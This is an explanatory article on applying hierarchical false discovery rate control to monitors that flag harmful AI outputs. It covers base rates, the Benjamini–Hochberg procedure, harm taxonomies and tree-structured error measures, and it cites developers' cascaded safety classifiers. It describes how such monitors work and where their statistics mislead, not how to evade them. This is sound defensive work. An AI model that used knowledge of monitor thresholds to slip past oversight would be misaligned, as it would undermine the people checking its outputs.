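# Hierarchical false discovery rate control for flagging harmful AI outputs

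## Why is a low false alarm rate not enough?

Hierarchical false discovery rate control is a family of statistical procedures for testing many hypotheses arranged in a tree, with broad hypotheses at the top and narrow ones at the bottom, while limiting the share of positive findings that are wrong. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate in a 1995 paper. It became popular in genetics, where a single experiment might test ten thousand genes. Companies that run large AI models now face a similar problem. They check enormous numbers of outputs for many kinds of harm, and nearly all of those outputs are harmless. The harms also form a tree, with broad categories such as violence divided into narrower ones such as threats and gore. No developer appears to have published a monitor that uses a tree-structured procedure, so the case for one rests on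 statistical theory and on trials of simpler, single-level methods.

### A monitor and its flags

A monitor scores a model's outputs and flags some of them for blocking or review. In the simplest design, a classifier gives each output one score per harm. If a score exceeds the threshold for that harm, the monitor flags the output and either withholds it or sends it to a human reviewer. The classifier is usually a smaller AI system than the model it monitors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a less restrictive response than blocking. When a biology classifier flags a request to the company's model Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead.

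Deployed monitors tend to have more than one stage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that scans every conversation for biology and cybersecurity topics and passes any matches to a slower reasoning model. That model classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. A person may review accounts that cross a risk threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a similar cascade at Anthropic. In one version, the first classifier, which used less compute, sent about a tenth of all traffic to the better one.

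Developers commonly describe a classifier by its recall, the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags. A reviewer working through the flags needs a different number, the share of flags that are wrong, which depends heavily on how rare the harm is.

### What rarity does to a good classifier

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 outputs, of which 0.1% are harmful, using a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate.

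| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

About 92% of the flags are wrong. A reviewer would read twelve flagged outputs, on average, to find one that was harmful. The 9,990 mistakes are 1% of the harmless outputs and 92% of the flags, so both percentages are correct and they answer different questions. In general, if π is the share of outputs that are harmful, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

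share of flags that are wrong = (1 − π)f / [πr + (1 − π)f].

For only 10% of flags to be wrong in this example, a monitor that still catches 900 harmful outputs could raise at most 100 wrong flags. Its false alarm rate would have to be 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the original 1%.

For many harms, one harmful output in a thousand is too high an assumption. OpenAI estimates in the GPT-5.6 card that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy before any outside safeguards are applied. For disallowed sexual content, the estimate is 0.07%. At the harassment rate, a million outputs would include 86 violations. The same classifier would flag about 77 of them along with some 10,000 harmless outputs, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations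 with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could badly distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compares its detection problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimated similarly low rates in its own data, with signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages and possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01%.

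These base rates are uncertain. In its card for the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated harassment violations at roughly 0.056% of turns, more than six times the later figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet its later simulations predicted about the same overall rate of violations for the two models. OpenAI had changed its simulation pipeline in between and no longer treats the old estimates as comparable. It also warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. A team that sets a threshold by putting an assumed π into the formula above could easily be off by a factor of several.

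A developer also cannot assume that the share of correct flags measured on a test set will hold in live traffic. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports a trial of SHIELD, a system that supervises conversations with AI companions. SHIELD caught 59.4% of the concerning conversations and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the appropriate ones, and 63.3% of its flags were correct. But 12.9% of the test conversations (64 of 498) were concerning. If only 0.1% of live conversations were harmful, and the recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, SHIELD would produce 594 correct flags and about 51,000 wrong ones per million conversations. The share of correct flags would drop from 63% to about 1%, even though the classifier had not changed.

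The false alarm rate can also change with the kind of text being monitored. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier classifiers against chemical and biological misuse wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam set, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a harder one. A monitor tuned on ordinary chat could therefore raise false alarms much more often on chemists' conversations.

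Developers respond by setting thresholds far tighter than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous system. The false alarm rate was therefore at most about 0.05%, but most of the flags could still have been wrong. If one output in 100,000 were harmful, a million outputs would contain ten harmful ones, and at least 490 of the system's 500 flags would be wrong.

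A cascade helps more directly because it raises the base rate of harm in the second stage. If the first stage passes on 100,000 of the million outputs, including all 1,000 harmful ones, harmful outputs make up 1% of the second stage's input. A second classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would then produce 900 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so the share of flags that are wrong would fall from 92% to 52%. The actual share would probably be higher, because the harmless outputs that pass the first stage are the ones that look most like harm.

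### Hypotheses, p-values and two kinds of error

In statistical terms, the monitor tests many hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that a particular harm is absent, for instance "this output contains no violence". Rejecting a null hypothesis is called a discovery, which for a monitor means raising a flag. A hypothesis can also concern a model's general habits rather than a single output. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, test claims such as that a model's summaries of famous novels run past 100 words at most 20% of the time. For both kinds of hypothesis, whether the null is true can be a matter of judgement in borderline cases. When OpenAI had clinicians rate model responses to users in distress, the clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time.

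A p-value measures how surprising the evidence would be if the null hypothesis were true. If only 2% of harmless outputs score at least as high as the one in question, its p-value is 0.02. Formally, when the null is true, the chance of a p-value at or below any number t must be at most t. Flagging every output with a p-value of at most 0.01, as in the worked example, therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 1%. But 92% of the outputs flagged in that example were harmless, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 1% chance that the output is harmless.

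One standard measure of error across many tests is the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false discovery. The usual way to limit it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error level by the number of tests. For a 5% limit over a million outputs, the monitor could flag only outputs with p-values below 0.00000005, which one harmless output in twenty million would have.

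Skipping the correction can produce false alarms even with short lists. To compare GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, OpenAI tested each category of disallowed content at a significance level of 0.1, "without correcting for multiple comparisons", and found two significant changes. In its research on deployment simulation, the method behind the estimates in this comparison, OpenAI tracked 20 categories of unwanted behaviour. If none of 20 categories had changed, testing each at 0.1 would still produce up to two false alarms on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one could be as high as 88%. The two changes in the GPT-5.6 card may well be real, but significance at the 0.1 level is weak evidence that they are.

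The other way to count is by proportion. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of flags in one run that are wrong:

FDP = wrong flags / max(all flags, 1).

The maximum in the denominator makes the FDP zero when there are no flags. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, or its average over imagined repetitions of the whole run. Madras and colleagues compare it to precision, a familiar machine learning measure of the share of flags that are right. An FDR of 10% corresponds roughly to an average precision of 90%.

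### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The standard method for controlling the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, or BH. Choose a target level α. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and write p(k) for the k-th smallest. Find the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ kα/m,

and reject the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. If no k satisfies the condition, reject nothing.

Here is the rule at work on five outputs, each tested for violence, with α = 0.10.

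| Rank k | p-value | Limit kα/m | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.08 | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.10 | No |

Rank 3 is the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit, so BH flags the first three outputs. These include the output with a p-value of 0.045, even though 0.045 exceeds the limit in its own row, because BH flags every output up to the largest passing rank. Bonferroni at the same level would compare every p-value with 0.02 and flag one output. With no correction, the monitor would flag four.

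Of m harmless outputs, about mt would have p-values below a cut-off t. If the monitor flags k outputs at that cut-off, the share flagged wrongly is at most about mt/k. To keep mt/k below α, t must stay below the limit, kα/m. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that this keeps the FDR at or below α when the p-values are independent. That condition is a serious complication because harm scores are seldom independent.

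We can now apply BH to the million outputs, again with α = 0.10. A cut-off of 0.01 gives 10,890 flags, and the limit for that many flags is 10,890 × 0.10 / 1,000,000, or about 0.001. The cut-off is about nine times too high, so BH does not use it. A cut-off of 0.0001 does pass if the classifier still catches 900 harmful outputs at that level. About 100 harmless outputs are flagged with them, making 1,000 flags in total, and the limit for 1,000 flags is 0.0001. BH thus arrives at the 0.01% false alarm rate that the earlier calculation showed was necessary, without being given the rate of harm, because it adapts to the number of small p-values in the batch. If harmful outputs do not score that far above the harmless ones, BH flags fewer of them and may flag none, and the FDR does not measure how many are missed.

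### When a proportion is the right thing to limit

FDR control suits a monitor whose flags go into a review queue because it distinguishes a tolerable share of wrong flags from an intolerable one. A hundred wrong flags among a thousand waste a tolerable amount of a reviewer's time, but a hundred among 110 make the queue nearly useless. Both count as failures under the family-wise error rate, since each contains at least one mistake. Requiring no mistakes across a million outputs would also discard most of the real detections.

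Family-wise control makes more sense when there are few tests and one false positive does lasting damage. Examples include banning an account or reporting a user to the police based on a single flag, and announcing that a model has a dangerous capability.

The right α depends on how much harm missed outputs and wrong flags would each do, and some developers have had reason to accept a very high share of wrong flags. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would mostly inconvenience legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. A strict FDR limit at launch could have forced the company to let through queries it wanted to stop. A retrained classifier later cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

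An FDR limit also holds only on average, which is a problem when harm is rare and batches are small. At OpenAI's harassment rate, about 92% of batches of 1,000 independent outputs would contain no violations. Every flag in such a batch is wrong, so the FDP is zero if the monitor flags nothing and 100% if it flags anything. Controlling the FDR at 10% means that at most one clean batch in ten produces any flags. That guarantee is useful to a safety team, but a reviewer who opened one of those flagged batches would find only false alarms.

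### Why the tests form a tree

So far each output has faced one test, but a real monitor looks for many harms, and its users need different levels of detail. An executive may want to know how much violent content a model produces, while a reviewer handling a case needs to know whether the output was a threat or gore. Running BH on a single list of all the harms limits the expected share of false flags across the whole list, but the share at any one level can still exceed that limit.

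The long list also produces more wrong flags. Twenty broad categories with five subcategories each make 100 narrow harms. If every narrow test has a false alarm rate of 1%, a completely harmless output gets one wrong flag on average. If the tests were independent, it would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. Harms overlap in practice (OpenAI notes that some messages show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance), so wrong flags would probably cluster on fewer outputs, but the average would still be one per output. For BH, a million outputs now mean 100 million tests. The cut-off for a run with 1,000 flags falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, so a harmful output needs a p-value a hundred times smaller to be flagged.

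Most of those narrow tests are unnecessary, since an output with no sign of violence hardly needs separate tests for threats and gore. A hierarchical procedure tests the broad categories first, then tests subcategories only under the categories it has flagged. With 1,000 flags at the broad level and five subcategories under each, it would run 5,000 narrow tests instead of 100 million.

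## What does each node in a tree of harms test?

A hierarchical procedure requires a harm taxonomy, meaning harm categories arranged in levels, and a null hypothesis for every node. The null hypothesis for a node labeled "violence" could be "this output contains no violence", "at most one output in a thousand contains violence" or "no output in today's batch contains violence". Strong evidence against one of these hypotheses may be weak evidence against another. Published taxonomies define the categories but not the hypotheses, so the designer has to specify a hypothesis for each node.

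### How current taxonomies are built

MLCommons, an industry association, built one of the smaller taxonomies for its safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) divides the taxonomy's 12 hazards into three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. The nonphysical hazards are hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and nonviolent crimes. Sexual content and specialised advice are contextual hazards because they are harmless in some applications.

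*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation classifier that the Singapore government uses. The classifier has six categories, four of which have two levels of severity. In the hate category, for example, discriminatory remarks are Level 1 and hate speech is Level 2.

Other taxonomies divide categories into narrower kinds of harm. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 1.5 million safety judgements about images, user requests and model responses, using 15 categories and 55 subcategories. Its "toxic" category has eight children, including threats, bullying, and horror and gore. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) trained a family of small safety classifiers on a three-level taxonomy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier with 46 written policies, which branch into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories.

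| Taxonomy | Size | What its classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 3 groups, 12 hazards | Whether a response violates any hazard |
| LionGuard 2 | 6 categories, 4 with two severity levels | Each category and level, plus safe or unsafe |
| SafeAtlas-VL | 15 categories, 55 subcategories | The 15 categories and five safety levels |
| Opir | 16, 126 and 854 labels | Whichever labels the user supplies |
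| HaloGuard 1.0 | 46 policies, 490 categories, 2,940 subcategories | 75 labels |

The largest counts overstate the number of harms. Seventeen of HaloGuard's policies, with 524 subcategories, cover ordinary harmless requests, and the other 29 list legitimate uses alongside the harmful ones. Opir has a "safe and benign" branch with 24 leaves and an "other or uncertain" branch with 12. Its other 818 leaves cover specific harms. A monitor doesn't need a null hypothesis for a harmless branch, since rejecting it would mean finding something harmless.

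Many of the narrow nodes also cannot be tested, because they have no score from which to compute a p-value. Wang and colleagues used their 55 subcategories to collect images, but their classifier predicts only the 15 categories above them. Even at that level, it chose the right category for only 76.7% of 3,900 test examples with a harm label. HaloGuard is also limited to users' prompts and does not yet check a model's outputs.

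Taxonomies also disagree about where a harm belongs. AILuminate lists threats under nonviolent crimes, along with fraud and drug offences. SafeAtlas-VL and Opir put threats under toxicity, while LionGuard 2 counts a threat of physical harm as violence. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) regrouped AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They joined violent crimes to indiscriminate weapons, and put sexual content, which AILuminate treats as contextual, with sex crimes and child exploitation. They merged hazards that had little training data or that a classifier could recognise from similar features. These are sensible reasons for training a classifier, but they do not guarantee that a reviewer will find a flag on a merged category useful.

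### Three ways to turn categories into hypotheses

Suppose a designer has chosen a tree with threats and gore under violence. The same categories can support three layouts, labeled in this table as output trees, a rate tree and a queue tree.

| | Output trees | Rate tree | Queue tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top null | Output i is harmless | At most r of outputs are harmful | No output in the batch is harmful |
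| Violence null | Output i contains no violence | At most r of outputs contain violence | No output in the batch contains violence |
| Threat null | Output i contains no threat | At most r of outputs contain threats | No output in the batch contains a threat |
| Leaves | The threat null above | The threat null above | "Output i contains no threat", for each output |
| Decision | Whether to block an output | What to report about a model | Which outputs to send to reviewers |

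With output trees, each output is the top node of its own tree. Let Y(i, c) = 1 if output i contains harm c, and 0 otherwise. The null at each lower node is Y(i, c) = 0, and the top null is that Y(i, c) = 0 for every harm on the list. "Harmless" therefore means free of the listed harms. AILuminate does not cover bias, so a biased answer could count as harmless under it. A monitor can block an output using only the top node's result. The lower nodes help it explain the block or choose a milder response, such as passing a biology question to a less capable model.

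Each node in a rate tree tests how often a model produces a harm, not whether a single output is harmful. Let q(c) be the long-run share of the model's outputs that contain harm c, for a specified kind of traffic. The null hypothesis is q(c) ≤ r, where r is the allowed limit, and rejecting it means concluding that the model exceeds that limit. Madras and colleagues' claim about the length of a model's summaries has the same form. A safety team can use these results to compare models or decide whether one needs more training.

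Failing to reject a rate null does not show that a model is within the limit. If the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 independent outputs will contain no violations about 14% of the time. A developer that wants to certify a model should reverse the null to "the rate exceeds r", so that only strong evidence of safety leads to a rejection.

AILuminate's grades resemble a rate tree, although they are based on comparing observed percentages with thresholds, not on testing hypotheses. A model earns "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its responses are violations, both overall and for each hazard. Ghosh and colleagues assign each violation to the hazard of the prompt that produced it. If a defamation prompt leads the model to help with a nonviolent crime instead, the violation counts against the defamation grade. The defamation node therefore measures how often defamation prompts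 produce harmful responses of any kind.

A queue tree starts with categories and ends with single outputs. If the null hypothesis "no output in the batch contains a threat" is rejected, the procedure searches for the outputs responsible, which then go to the reviewers who handle threats. The category nodes are most useful when the harm is rare or the batch is small. At OpenAI's estimated harassment rate, most batches of 1,000 outputs would contain no violations, but a batch of a million would almost certainly contain some, so rejecting the null hypothesis for the larger batch would reveal nothing new.

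The same leaf, such as "output 17 contains no threat", can belong to different families in an output tree and a queue tree. In an output tree, its family contains the hypotheses for the other kinds of violence in output 17. In a queue tree, its family contains the threat hypotheses for all the other outputs. Suppose the leaf's p-value is 0.004 and the procedure applies BH at 0.10 within each family, ignoring any adjustment for the levels above. In a family of five, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.02, so BH flags the output. In a family of 1,000, that limit is 0.0001, so BH does not flag the output if the other p-values are all large. But if 50 other outputs have smaller p-values, the limit at rank 51 is 0.0051 and BH flags it. A threat is therefore easier to flag in a queue tree when other outputs in the batch also contain threats.

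### How a parent's null relates to its children's

Testing from the top down makes sense only if the hypotheses are logically connected. In *Testing hypotheses on a tree*, Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017) introduced TreeBH, a procedure for trees in which each hypothesis has one parent and a true null makes every null beneath it true. For example, if an output contains no violence, it contains no threats, so a procedure that correctly stops at "no violence" misses no harms below that node.

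Most of their theory concerns a stricter rule, under which a parent null is true exactly when all its children's nulls are true. In set notation the parent is the intersection of its children:

H(violence) = H(threats) ∩ H(gore) ∩ …

This also implies that an output containing violence must contain at least one of the listed kinds. Every correct flag on a parent can then be explained by a more specific harm in the output. A designer can also calculate the parent's p-value from its children's p-values, without training a separate classifier for violence.

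Bogomolov and colleagues illustrate their tree with a study of mouth bacteria and tooth decay. The top null hypothesis is that the bacteria are unrelated to decay, and the levels below follow the biological classification from phylum to class. Biologists have already assigned each class of bacteria to one phylum, but people who write harm taxonomies have to create their own hierarchy.

A classifier's designers can require its overall verdict to agree with its category verdicts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues do this by defining a prompt as safe when none of their seven categories is flagged. Tan and colleagues trained LionGuard 2 with a separate safe-or-unsafe output alongside its six categories, and the two sometimes conflict. Across 43,075 benchmark samples, it classified 4.19% as unsafe without flagging any category, and flagged a category in 0.70% that it classified as safe. Top-down testing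 would flag the first group as unsafe without identifying a category. For the second group, it would stop at the overall verdict and never test the flagged category. Using the highest category score as the overall score would remove the conflict, but Tan and colleagues kept the separate output because it improved performance.

The strict rule can fail for rates even with a perfect taxonomy. Suppose the limit is 0.1% at every node, 0.08% of outputs contain threats, and a different 0.08% contain gore. Both child nulls are true, but 0.16% of outputs contain violence, so the parent null is false. Stopping at the parent is still safe, because threats cannot be more common than violence as a whole.

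That protection disappears if the limit for threats is stricter than the limit for violence. Suppose a developer tolerates violence in 0.1% of outputs but threats in only 0.01%. If 0.05% of outputs contain violence, all of it threats, the violence null is true and the threat null is false. A procedure that stops at the violence node misses a model that produces threats at five times the limit. The developer could avoid this by setting each child's limit at least as high as its parent's, or by redefining the parent null as "every kind of violence is within its own limit".

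AILuminate's grades have a similar problem because the overall and per-hazard percentages have different denominators. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Twelve violations would give an overall rate of 0.1%, low enough for an "Excellent" grade, but if all twelve came from self-harm prompts, the rate for that hazard would be 1.2%. Anyone who checked the separate hazards only after a poor overall result would miss the high self-harm rate.

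In a queue tree, the bottom step always satisfies the strict rule. For example, "No output in the batch contains a threat" is true exactly when "output i contains no threat" is true for every i. Whether the steps above it satisfy the rule depends on the taxonomy.

### Where harm taxonomies break the rule

Some subcategories have two natural parents. OpenAI's moderation system has a category for hateful content that is also threatening, and Tan and colleagues had to assign it to both hate and violence when they translated it into their own taxonomy. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, aimed for mutually exclusive categories when they arranged more than 66 harms under 11 headings, but fraud appears under both economic and financial harm, and political oppression under both social and political harm. These duplicates arise partly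 because one branch of the taxonomy covers harm to individuals and the other covers harm to institutions and wider systems, and a single scam can hurt both.

Each node in a tree has at most one parent, but threatening hate belongs under both hate and violence. If a designer places it under hate alone, an output can contain violence while every null beneath violence is true. If the designer puts copies under both parents, one threat can produce two flags from the same evidence. Some procedures avoid this choice by allowing a node to have several parents. An output that contains two separate harms still fits the tree, though it can make the tests statistically dependent.

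The rule also fails when a harm fits no listed child. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues widened two of their seven categories beyond the AILuminate hazards they came from. Their sensitive information category includes leaks of confidential company data, which AILuminate does not cover. In a tree with the seven categories as parents and the 12 hazards as leaves, a leaked company memo could make the parent null false while all the leaf nulls were true. If the parent's p-value were computed from the leaves, a monitor would probably miss the leak at both levels. A separate classifier for the parent could still catch it, but reviewers would receive only the broad flag.

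Catch-all categories are a partial remedy. LionGuard 2 has one for all other misconduct and HaloGuard has a general harmful policy, but both sit near the top of their taxonomies, so they cover an entirely unlisted harm but not an unlisted kind of violence. To restore the strict rule, a designer would need an "other" child under every parent, with a null such as "this output contains no violence of an unlisted kind". A classifier would have to learn that category from miscellaneous examples, which may look nothing like the next new kind of violence. Opir's "other or uncertain" branch is even harder to interpret because it combines unlisted harms with cases that may not be harmful at all.

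Severity grades break the rule because they are ordered steps, not separate kinds of harm. In LionGuard 2, any output that reaches Level 2 has also reached Level 1. A designer could test "this output contains no discriminatory or hateful content" and, beneath it, "this output contains no hate speech". If the first null is true, so is the second, and testing can safely stop at the first. But a discriminatory remark that falls short of hate speech makes the parent null false and leaves its only child null true. Calculating the parent's p-value from that child would test for hate speech twice.

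The designer could instead use two siblings, "discriminatory but not hate speech" and "hate speech", which together cover everything the parent covers. The strict rule then holds, but the procedure loses some ability to detect harm. A classifier might assign a very high probability to an output being at least discriminatory but give no indication of whether it is hate speech. The evidence would then be strong for the parent and weak for both siblings.

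SafeAtlas-VL's five safety levels need even more care, because for requests and responses they record agreement among three automated judges. At the top level all three label the content unsafe, and at the middle levels they disagree. The order is somewhat related to perceived risk. In a test by Wang and colleagues, people picked the higher-level item of a pair as riskier 80.2% of the time when the items were two or more levels apart, and 61.8% of the time when the levels were adjacent. But a mild insult that all three judges label unsafe can rank above a serious threat on which they disagree. The judges' disagreement is better treated as evidence about whether a harm is present, and reflected in the p-value, than as another level of the tree.

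## Which mistakes should be counted when flags sit at several levels?

A limit on the FDR is hard to interpret without a definition of what counts as one flag. Suppose a monitor flags a batch for violence, then for threats, and then flags the one output that contains a threat. All three flags are about the same piece of text. Counting them as three, as one, or separately at each level gives different error rates, and a procedure that limits one of these rates may exceed the limit on another. Peterson, Bogomolov and colleagues (2015), in *Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries*, advise geneticists to choose both the error measure and the definition of a discovery before testing.

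### Ten flags, counted several ways

In this example, a small queue tree has three levels: broad categories, narrower harms and single outputs. Flags at the upper two levels concern the whole batch. This table lists every flag the monitor raised.

| Broad category | Narrow harm | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Violence (right) | Threats (right) | 1, 2 and 3 (right), 4 (wrong) |
| | Gore (right) | None flagged |
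| Weapons (right) | Explosives (wrong) | 5 (wrong) |

The batch contains a weapons violation involving firearms, so the weapons flag is right and the explosives flag is wrong. The gore flag is also right, although the monitor could not identify which output was responsible. The counts below exclude the top node.

| Measure | Flags it counts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | All ten | 3/10 = 30% |
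| Level-restricted, broad categories | Two | 0/2 = 0% |
| Level-restricted, narrow harms | Three | 1/3 = 33% |
| Level-restricted, outputs | Five | 2/5 = 40% |
| Outer-node | Gore and the five outputs | 2/6 = 33% |
| Multilayer | Each level separately, without the gore flag | 0%, 50% and 40% |
| Selective, narrow harms | Average over the two broad categories | 50% |
| Selective, outputs | Weighted average over the three narrow harms | 9/16 = 56% |

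These are FDPs for a single run, not FDRs.

### Full-tree, level-restricted and outer-node FDR

The full-tree, level-restricted and outer-node rates come from Yekutieli's *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate–Controlling Methodology* (2008). The full-tree rate counts every flag at every level, so it can credit the same finding more than once. For the threat in Output 1, the monitor gets three correct flags: violence, threats and the output itself. Organ, Kenney and Gu object to this kind of counting in *Setwise Hierarchical Variable Selection and the Generalized Linear Step-Up Procedure* (2026) because a broad finding adds nothing once a narrower one implies it.

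A designer can lower the full-tree FDP by adding levels to the tree. Putting a node like AILuminate's "physical hazards" above violence and weapons would add one correct flag and lower the FDP from 30% to 27%, though the queue would still hold the same five outputs.

A level-restricted rate counts only the flags at one level. Bogomolov and colleagues consider level-specific rates easier to interpret and to share with other scientists. Readers can understand a statement such as "on average, at most 10% of the harm categories we report are false" without an explanation of the tree. But the statement covers only the level it names. In the example, every broad flag is right, but two of the five output flags are wrong.

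The outer-node rate counts only flags with no flagged descendants, which are the most specific findings on each branch. This suits someone who wants to know exactly what the monitor found. Running BH on the whole tree and then discarding the redundant flags breaks the guarantee, because the discarded flags tend to be correct. A broad null is false whenever any null beneath it is false, so broad flags are more often right than narrow ones. In the example, discarding the redundant flags removes three correct flags and one wrong one.

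The effect can be much larger. In a toy tree from *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018), the FDP rises from one in six to one in three. *Catch me if you can* (Gablenz and Sabatti, 2023) gives an example in which two of ten findings are wrong, and both are among the five most specific. Katsevich and colleagues also simulated tests on a tree of 19,154 disease codes, and BH followed by this kind of filtering failed to keep the FDR at its target. A procedure meant to control the outer-node rate has to allow for the filtering when it sets its threshold.

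Even when the outer-node rate is correctly controlled, a vague flag such as "there is gore somewhere in this batch" counts as much as a precise one such as "output 1 contains a threat". If the monitor later found the output with the gore, the new flag would replace the old one and the count would not change. Organ and colleagues propose giving each flag a weight of one divided by the number of items it covers. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, the gore flag would then count as a thousandth of a discovery, and the outer-node FDP would rise from 33% to about 40%. They designed these weights for choosing variables in predictive models, but the reasoning also applies to a queue of outputs.

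### Holding every level at once

Many teams will want a guarantee at more than one level. Running BH separately at each level provides this, but the results can contradict each other. Barber and Ramdas (2016), in *The p-filter*, give an example with 20 p-values in four groups of five. BH flags one group without flagging any hypothesis in it, and flags a hypothesis in a group it does not flag. A monitor with these results would flag the threats category but give reviewers no output to read, and would flag an output in a category reported as clean. Deleting the contradictory flags loses the FDR guarantee, because it can raise the proportion of remaining flags that are wrong.

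Barber and Ramdas instead aim for multilayer control. If layer m divides the items into groups, then

FDP(m) = wrongly flagged groups in layer m / max(all flagged groups in layer m, 1),

and the expected value of FDP(m) must stay at or below a chosen limit α(m) for every layer simultaneously. A group counts as flagged only if it contains a flagged item, and wrongly flagged if every null in it is true. This is why the gore flag disappears from the multilayer row of the table, and why the share of wrong flags among narrow harms rises to 50%.

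The layers do not have to fit inside one another. A safety team could group the same outputs by harm, by customer and by language, and limit the FDR for all three groupings. However, an output is flagged only if it passes a test in every layer. The p-filter never flags more items than BH at the same item-level limit, and it often flags fewer.

### Why grouping the flags afterwards fails

Controlling the FDR for single outputs does not control it for the categories those outputs fall into. Suppose BH flags 100 outputs, ten of them wrongly. The 90 correct flags belong to two categories, harassment and sexual content, while the ten wrong ones fall into ten other categories, one in each. The FDP for outputs is 10%. A list of the harms found in the batch would contain twelve categories, ten of them false, so the FDP for categories is 83%.

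Correct flags pile up in the few categories where there is real harm, but wrong ones can land anywhere. When each wrong flag falls in a different category with no real harm, grouping leaves the number of errors unchanged and shrinks the total. Katsevich and Sabatti (2017), in *Multilayer Knockoff Filter*, express this as an approximation:

group FDP ≈ (flagged items / flagged groups) × item FDP.

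In the example, the 83% is 100/12 × 10%. Katsevich and Sabatti showed the problem on simulated data with 500 variables in 50 groups of ten. All 70 variables with real effects were in ten of the groups. A standard method with a target of 20% produced an FDP of 21% for single variables and 58% for groups.

The inflation is smaller when mistakes cluster. If all ten wrong flags were in one category, the report would list three categories and only one would be false. Harm classifiers may well make clustered mistakes, as Anthropic's earlier misuse classifiers did on hard chemistry questions. The list of categories would then be more accurate, but anyone reviewing the false category would find only mistakes.

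A family-wise guarantee still holds when outputs are grouped into categories. If no flagged output is wrong, no category flagged because of those outputs can be wrong. An FDR guarantee may not hold after grouping, because the FDR is a ratio and grouping changes its denominator.

### How a pooled rate hides a bad category

Suppose a monitor raises 100 harassment flags, of which two are wrong, and five weapons flags, of which four are wrong. Pooling them gives six wrong flags out of 105, or 5.7%, which would satisfy a 10% limit even though 80% of the weapons flags are wrong. Averaging the two categories' proportions of wrong flags, 2% and 80%, gives 41%.

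The selective FDR (sFDR) takes this kind of average. Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Hypotheses on a tree*, define it for a tree of any depth. For each level ℓ,

sFDP(ℓ) = Σ w(F) × FDP(F), and sFDR(ℓ) = E[sFDP(ℓ)].

The sum runs over every family F that the procedure tests at level ℓ, meaning every family whose parent it has flagged. The weight w(F) is 1 divided by the product of the numbers of flags in the families that contain F's parent and each ancestor above it.

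In the ten-flag tree, the outputs under threats form a family with an FDP of 1/4. The monitor flagged two narrow harms under violence and two broad categories at the top, so this family has weight 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4. The gore family has the same weight and an FDP of zero. Explosives is the only narrow flag under weapons, so its outputs have weight 1/(1 × 2) = 1/2 and an FDP of 1. The total is

1/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 9/16.

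The same number can be worked out from the bottom of the tree upwards:

1. Give each flagged output a score of 1 if the flag is wrong and 0 if it is right.
2. Give each flagged narrow harm the average score of its flagged outputs, or 0 if it has none. Threats gets 1/4, gore 0 and explosives 1.
3. Average again within each broad category. Violence gets 1/8 and weapons gets 1.
4. Average the broad categories to get 9/16.

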